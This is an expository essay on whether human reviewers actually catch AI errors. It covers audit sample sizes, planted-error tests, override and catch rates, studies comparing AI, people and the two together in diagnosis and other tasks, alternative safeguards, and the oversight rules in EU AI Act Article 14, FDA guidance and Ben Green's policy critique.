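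An audit that finds no errors can still put an upper limit on the error rate. If a share p of outputs is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen outputs are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 audited outputs with no errors, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. If the auditor finds one error, showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 470 outputs. The AI system that drafted company figures for *Counting the Bandages* made no errors of its own in 140 drafts, which shows only that its error rate was probably below 2.1%.

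The Houston examiners reached 304 definite conclusions about matches and exclusions without a mistake, which would put their error rate below about 1% if the conclusions were independent. But the conclusions are grouped into 51 cases, and 51 cases without a mistake show only that fewer than about 6% of cases contain one.

In the example with 10,000 outputs, the reviewer accepts 8,932, of which 112 are wrong. A thorough audit of 300 accepted outputs would find nearly four errors on average, with only a 2% chance of finding none. Auditors miss errors too, so it makes sense to plant a few in their sample as well.

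### Tests that make reviewers look too good

Planted errors tend to be obvious. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), an AI model inserted contradictions into research papers, and people who checked 50 of the contradictions found that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences. A reviewer could notice such a sentence without understanding the paper. In *Counting the Bandages*, some errors used another company's figure, so the same number appeared in the draft twice. The AI reviewer caught 89% of these errors, but only 44% to 67% of the other kinds.

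Asking colleagues whether the planted errors look real is not enough. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people took 84% of the AI-written programs for students' work. But the AI's bugs were tidier than real ones, and most were of two kinds.

Kumar and colleagues' best model scored 0.847 out of 1 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones, on a measure that combines the share of bugs found with the share of reports that are right. Whether the bugs were planted or real explains only part of this gap. The planted bugs were in code changes with a median of five lines, compared with 117 for the real ones. The researchers also labelled the real bugs automatically from the lines that programmers had changed, some of which may have been only reformatted.

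Reusing the AI's own past mistakes avoids much of this. Reporting a catch rate for each kind of error and weighting it by how often the AI makes that kind also helps. Suppose a law firm's reviewers catch 90% of invented cases and 40% of misstated holdings. A test with equal numbers of each gives an overall catch rate of 65%. If nine in ten of the AI's actual errors are misstated holdings, the catch rate in practice is 45%.

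Reviewers who know they are being tested may take more care, which is why the Houston laboratory hides its mock cases. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, a review of tests for forensic examiners, compares such tests to calibrating an instrument. Examiners who pass may still be inaccurate in the field, but a failure undermines any claim that their work is accurate. A bad result is therefore useful even when reviewers know about the test. If they catch only 44% of errors under those conditions, they are unlikely to do better in routine work. An organisation can also tell staff that it plants errors but not when, which seems fairer than complete secrecy.

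### Missing content that nobody planted

False statements are easier to plant than omissions, but omissions may be more common. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts that found six omissions and one false statement, which said the patient had received a splint and dressing. Five of the six doctors who used that draft removed the false statement. A test that planted only false statements would have covered just one of these seven errors, and probably the easiest to catch.

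The researchers then looked at notes that doctors had written without AI for the six patients whose AI drafts had omissions. In 21 of the 36 notes, the doctor had left out the same item as the AI. The researchers suggest that these items mattered little. They may be right, but doctors and the AI may also overlook the same things, in which case a doctor who reviews the draft is a poor safeguard against its omissions.

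A hospital can plant an omission by deleting an allergy or a test result from a correct letter. This covers only the omissions that someone thought of. To find others, an auditor can read the patient's record and list what the letter should contain before reading it. Because the record may be incomplete, some audits should include a call to the patient, much as the SNAP auditors interview households again.

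### Figures that organisations already collect

Most review software records how often people accept the AI's output, how long they take and what they change. These figures can reveal that a review step isn't working, but none of them can confirm that it works.

An override rate means little without the AI's measured error rate to compare it with. Ghanem argues that a person who never overrides a system with known errors "is not reviewing", which is fair only once that person has reviewed enough outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, there is a 36% chance that a run of 50 contains no errors, but almost no chance that a run of 500 does. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that a high override rate is not necessarily a good sign either, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the rate. In the example above, the reviewers flagged nearly 11% of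 outputs and still missed more than half of the errors.

An organisation learns more by checking a sample of the decisions. Checking overrides shows what share were right and what share were false alarms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends also auditing a sample of agreements, and asking reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the AI. A reason such as "dose matches medication chart" gives the auditor something to check, although a hurried reviewer could paste it into every letter.

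Review time is useful mainly for spotting reviews that were too short to include the check. If opening the operation note takes a minute and the median review takes 20 seconds, most reviewers aren't comparing the dates. A long review is much weaker evidence that the reviewer would catch an error, since Recchia's freelancers spent about 20 minutes on each question and still grew more confident in wrong answers.

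The amount of editing is an even weaker guide. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, doctors left 14.9% of 960 AI-written notes unchanged, and the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. Some of that range must come from differences in style and specialty. In the study of patient messages, doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, but 65% to 75% of the doctors failed to fix the errors, so some evidently edited a draft and left the error in it.

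*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests tracking near misses and how often reviewers pass a case to someone more senior. An organisation can also count the corrections it makes after release, such as when a family doctor rings about a dose or an opposing lawyer can't find a cited case. This count is a minimum for the number of errors that got through review, because it includes only those somebody noticed.

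## Deciding whether to rely on review, and what the law requires

Whether a review step that catches 44% of errors is worth keeping depends on how the work would go without it. To find out, an organisation has to run the same cases with the AI alone, with a person alone, and with the person reviewing the AI. It needs the AI-alone run to tell whether the reviewer adds anything, and the person-alone run to tell whether the AI does.

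### The AI, the person and the two together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments that had measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, a small difference but probably not due to chance. It did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. A hospital that compares its doctors' performance before and after it introduces an AI system will therefore usually see an improvement, even if the AI would have done better without them.

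Whether combining people with AI helped depended on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed both, and did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and others, which used the same interface and an equally accurate AI for different tasks.

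| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On 100 hotel reviews, the AI alone makes 27 mistakes and a person working with it makes 31, so people introduce four more mistakes than they correct. On 100 bird pictures, they correct 17 more than they introduce. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI, which would explain both results.

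Results varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular organisation. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, before today's models. There was a loss of 0.27 on tasks where people chose between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19, which could be due to chance, on tasks where they created something, such as a text. A lawyer who rewrites an AI-drafted brief may therefore gain more from working with the AI than a doctor who accepts or rejects its diagnosis. Explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference.

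Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reply in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that these experiments gave people little chance to find out when the AI was wrong. In the typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. People and AI together did 0.3 standard deviations better than the better of the two alone when people got both explanations and the right answers, and 0.31 worse when they got explanations without the answers. The gain could be due to chance, and no study varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the contrast.

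A hospital could act on this by showing reviewers how past cases turned out, but probably not after every case. In the visual search experiments, constant feedback made people less willing to report rare targets. A monthly session on the cases where the reviewer and the AI disagreed would probably be more useful.

### What an objection does

The same reviewers can improve the results or ruin them, depending on what happens when they object. Suppose an AI system gives yes-or-no answers and an objection simply reverses the answer. Let e be the AI's error rate, f the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer reverses, and s the share of its right answers that the reviewer reverses. Review then reduces the number of errors only if

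e × f > (1 − e) × s

The teaching experts in *EduPanel* objected to 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If every objection reverses the answer, reviewers with these rates reduce errors only when the AI is wrong more than 18.5% of the time. In the earlier example of 10,000 outputs with 200 errors, they would correct 88 errors but make 980 right answers wrong, leaving 1,092 errors. If a specialist settled each objection correctly, only 112 errors would remain.

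An error count treats a missed cancer and a needless scan as equally bad, which a hospital wouldn't do. With these figures, reversing answers is still worthwhile if correcting one miss matters more than avoiding about 11 needless scans. Before it sees the results, an organisation should decide how many needless scans it would accept to correct one miss, because afterwards it will be tempted to choose a number that favours the existing arrangement.

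### When the AI is the better judge

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez describes, in which the model alone outscored the doctors who used it. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, and graders marked the reasoning as well as the diagnosis. Part of the model's lead may have come from its prompt, which the researchers had refined. The doctors wrote their own prompts, and more than a third of those given the model had used it at most once before. The trial took place in late 2023, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

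On hard cases, the gap between AI and doctors is now wide. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) announced a study in *Science* that compared Microsoft AI's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Each case began with limited information, and the doctor or the AI asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis. A separate AI system answered from the patient's record, and another compared the diagnosis with the documented one. *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (*ICT&health*, 2026) reports the results.

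| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 emergency department records | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The physicians could consult reference materials on the complex cases. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), also tracked the cost of tests, because a doctor or an AI could otherwise do well by ordering every test.

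These figures are a strong reason not to let a generalist freely overrule the AI on such cases. If the AI's and the physician's mistakes were unrelated, then in 100 complex cases only the AI would be right in about 53, and only the physician in about six. A physician who insisted on their own diagnosis would replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one nearly nine times as often as they corrected a wrong one. Their mistakes are probably related, because some cases are hard for everyone, and the physician would then correct even fewer of the AI's errors.

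But the cases were simulations, and the benchmark gave the AI any information it requested that was in the record. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that a model also outperformed doctors at diagnosing real patients. David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System, called the model quite accurate but said it was still unclear how to use such a model in clinical work in a way that improves care. He also said that arriving at a difficult final diagnosis isn't necessarily typical of what happens in medicine.

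A reviewer who is worse than the AI at diagnosis may still have information it lacks. Suppose a patient tells a nurse that she stopped taking her blood pressure tablets two weeks ago, and nobody writes it down. The AI attributes her high reading to the drug not working and recommends a stronger one. The nurse is right to object, however accurate the AI is on average, because its accuracy was measured on cases where the record was complete.

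This suggests limiting what a reviewer can do alone when the AI is the better judge. The nurse could add the missing fact to the record and run the system again. If the recommendation still seems wrong, a doctor could overrule it and write down which fact the AI ignored. An objection that rests only on a different reading of the same evidence would go to a specialist. The hospital would have to test this arrangement too, since models sometimes change their answers for no good reason when the input changes.

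The other argument for keeping a reviewer is that someone has to answer for the decision. A harmed patient can demand an explanation from a doctor and sue a hospital, but can do neither with a model. This is a good reason to make a person or an organisation responsible, but it doesn't show that the person should check every output. Naito cites the anthropologist Madeleine Elish, who uses the term "moral crumple zone" for someone who takes the blame without real control. A hospital can avoid putting its pharmacists in that position by making a senior manager answerable for the decision to use the AI and giving that manager the power to stop its use.

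Some people would accept a token review if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people do. Naito objects that high-stakes work should be judged by the number of serious failures, which can rise even as the error rate falls. If an AI system halves the error rate from 2% to 1% but the volume triples from 10,000 outputs to 30,000, errors rise from 200 to 300. That is a fair warning to a court that receives three times as many filings. It is less convincing if the extra 20,000 outputs are diagnoses for patients who would otherwise have had none, because those patients would not have had an error-free service without the AI.

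### Safeguards for errors that reviewers miss

If testing shows that reviewers miss the errors that matter most, a different safeguard may catch them, but each safeguard catches only some kinds of error.

| Safeguard | Errors it covers | Errors it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic check against a source or test | Invented citations, figures that don't match the record, code that fails a test | Mistakes in the source, sound facts wrongly applied, omissions nobody listed |
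| Refusing unfamiliar cases | Errors on kinds of input that nobody tested | Errors on cases that look ordinary |
| Independent second reading | Errors that only one reader makes | Errors that both make |
| Narrower use | Errors that cluster in one type of work | Errors scattered across the rest |
| Delayed or reversible action | Errors that show up before the harm is permanent | Errors that nobody notices, and immediate harm |
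| Limit on volume | Errors that reviewers miss for lack of time | Errors that more time wouldn't reveal |

In the discharge letter with three mistakes, a simple program could compare the dose and the operation date with the record and flag both. It would miss a penicillin allergy mentioned only in a 2019 clinic letter unless someone had programmed it to search old letters. Naito doubts that AI can take over such checks, because a checker that works by probability needs checking too. That is true, but people need checking as well. An organisation can plant errors to measure an AI checker's catch rate, as it does for a human reviewer. In Anthropic's test of dangerous commands, the automated check did far better than the testers.

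Refusal works best as a rule in the software around the model. For example, if a hospital tested its system only on adults, the software can block requests for letters about children. Relying on the model to decline is riskier, because the models Zhou's team tested did not decline more often as tasks got harder. The rule does not prevent errors on routine adult cases.

A second reading is independent only if the reader doesn't see the AI's answer. The organisation can then combine the two judgements by a fixed rule instead of having the reader review the AI's answer. Suppose a radiologist estimates a 20% chance of cancer and the AI estimates 70%. The average is 45%, so a clinic that recalls anyone above 30% would call the patient back for more tests. Berger and colleagues note that combining judgements statistically in this way reliably does better than either judge alone, unlike most arrangements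 in which people see the AI's advice. The method requires judgements expressed as numbers or categories, so it suits reading X-rays better than reviewing legal briefs.

Narrowing what the AI is used for can remove an error. The hospital could copy the list of medicines directly from the prescribing system and have the AI write only the account of the patient's stay. The AI could then no longer turn 2.5 mg into 25 mg in the list, though it could still do so in the account. A delay before an error causes harm gives people time to notice it. If software keeps deleted files for 30 days, people have that long to restore any that an agent deleted by mistake. A pharmacist who rings patients three days after discharge can correct a wrong stop date before it matters, but the call comes too late for someone who took ten times the right dose on the first evening.

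Sometimes reviewers could catch the errors but don't have time. Naito's condition is that the number of outputs multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If a journal receives 500 papers a month that need two hours each, and its reviewers have 600 hours, they can review 60% of the papers properly or spend 72 minutes on every paper. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

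If the total work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much enters review, based on features that software can count, such as pages and references, so that nobody has to judge the content first. Honest authors would also wait longer under this limit. It matters less to a hospital, where the number of patients restricts the number of letters, than to courts, journals and patent offices, where anyone can submit more.

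### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act asks for

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems for screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness and helping judges research the law. It does not include software that helps a law firm draft briefs.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it isn't working properly, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware that they may rely too much on its output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training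 and authority.

These obligations do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* explains. The new date for systems on the Annex III list is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU safety law, it is 2 August 2028. *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, explains that the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards.

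Reviewers need both the ability and the authority to overrule a system. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard. Skitka's students knew that their aid was fallible and still followed most of its wrong recommendations, and training did not make the doctors in Lahore immune to wrong advice. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so a developer could provide a stop button, a warning about over-reliance and a good manual for a system whose errors reviewers almost never catch. It is unclear whether regulators would call that effective oversight. The technical standards could help by specifying how to test whether oversight is effective.

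Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera to a database. With some exceptions for law enforcement and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second check helps less if the same lookalikes fool both people, and both also see that the software has already proposed a match. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* reviews earlier face-matching experiments in which people helped by AI were never more accurate than the AI alone, so the second person may add less protection than the rule implies.

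### The FDA's condition for clinical software

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical decision support software, which gives health professionals recommendations about a patient. To qualify, the software must let them independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation when they diagnose or treat someone. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify, so the mammography systems described earlier are still regulated as devices.

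The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. In it, the agency asks developers to explain in plain language what the software is for, what data it uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how well it did in testing. In the 2022 version, the FDA expected exempt software to offer a list of options instead of a single answer. Under the revised version, it does not intend to enforce the device rules merely because software gives one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate.

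Software that fails the condition can still reach the market, but the FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence that it is safe and effective. The condition therefore lets a clinician's ability to check the recommendation replace some of the FDA's own scrutiny.

That trade is sound when a clinician can check the basis quickly. For example, if software warns that two drugs interact and links to the relevant page of a drug reference, a doctor can read that page in a minute. The trade is much weaker when the basis is a statistical pattern across hundreds of variables, because a plain-language account of the method won't show whether it has gone wrong for this patient. In Jabbour's experiment, highlighted images barely helped clinicians who used a biased model, and Recchia's freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers after researching them. The legal test is whether a clinician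 can review the basis, whereas those experiments measured whether people who could do so found the error.

A developer could close this gap before claiming the exemption by giving clinicians some correct and some wrong recommendations, each with the full explanation, and reporting how many of each kind they accepted. This test is more important when the screen shows only one recommendation, because the clinician has no second option there to compare it with.

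### Green's case for proving that oversight works

Ben Green argues that governments should not rely on human oversight until someone has shown that it works. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, last revised 2022) surveys 41 policies. Some restrict decisions made by software alone, some stress that officials keep their discretion, and others require human involvement to be "meaningful".

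Green finds the same two flaws across these policies. First, people mostly can't provide the oversight the policies require, because they defer to bad advice and overrule good advice in harmful ways. Second, the policies give agencies a reason to adopt unreliable algorithms, on the grounds that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the front-line official who approved the decision is blamed, while the agency that chose the algorithm and the company that sold it avoid responsibility.

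Green would shift the burden to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval.

Suppose a welfare office wants software to flag benefit claims for fraud, with a caseworker confirming each flag. Under many existing policies, the caseworker's signature would be enough. Under Green's proposal, the office would have to show before using the software that caseworkers can tell false flags from true ones. If they confirmed 85% of the false flags in a trial, the office would have to change the process, find another safeguard or abandon the software.

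The evidence against human overseers is not settled enough to support the argument. As Berger and colleagues' point about feedback suggests, caseworkers who learn how their past decisions turned out might do better than participants in a single-session experiment. But this is more a reason to test caseworkers under realistic conditions than to assume they will cope, so it fits Green's proposal quite well.

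Cost is a more serious difficulty. A small council may not be able to afford a trial, and requiring proof could keep out software that is flawed but better than the officials who now decide alone. Those officials rarely have to prove their own accuracy. Including a group of officials who decide without the software would make the trial a fair comparison. Several councils that want the same software could share one trial, provided their caseworkers and claims are similar.

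Human review also has value that a catch rate doesn't measure. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person with the power to change the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software. An appeal can give them that chance and, unlike routine approval, lets them add facts that were missing from the file. But an appeal protects only people who know the decision was wrong and have time to contest it.

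Parts of Green's proposal have reached official guidance. The British data protection regulator advises setting a sample size and an acceptable error rate for testing reviewers, which is a step toward requiring evidence, though without the public vote. American policy has moved less. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) writes that keeping a person in the loop is fast becoming the default safeguard for AI in government, in the White House's policy framework and new state legislation. Some of the state bills also require impact assessments, in which an agency could report how many of the AI's errors its reviewers caught.
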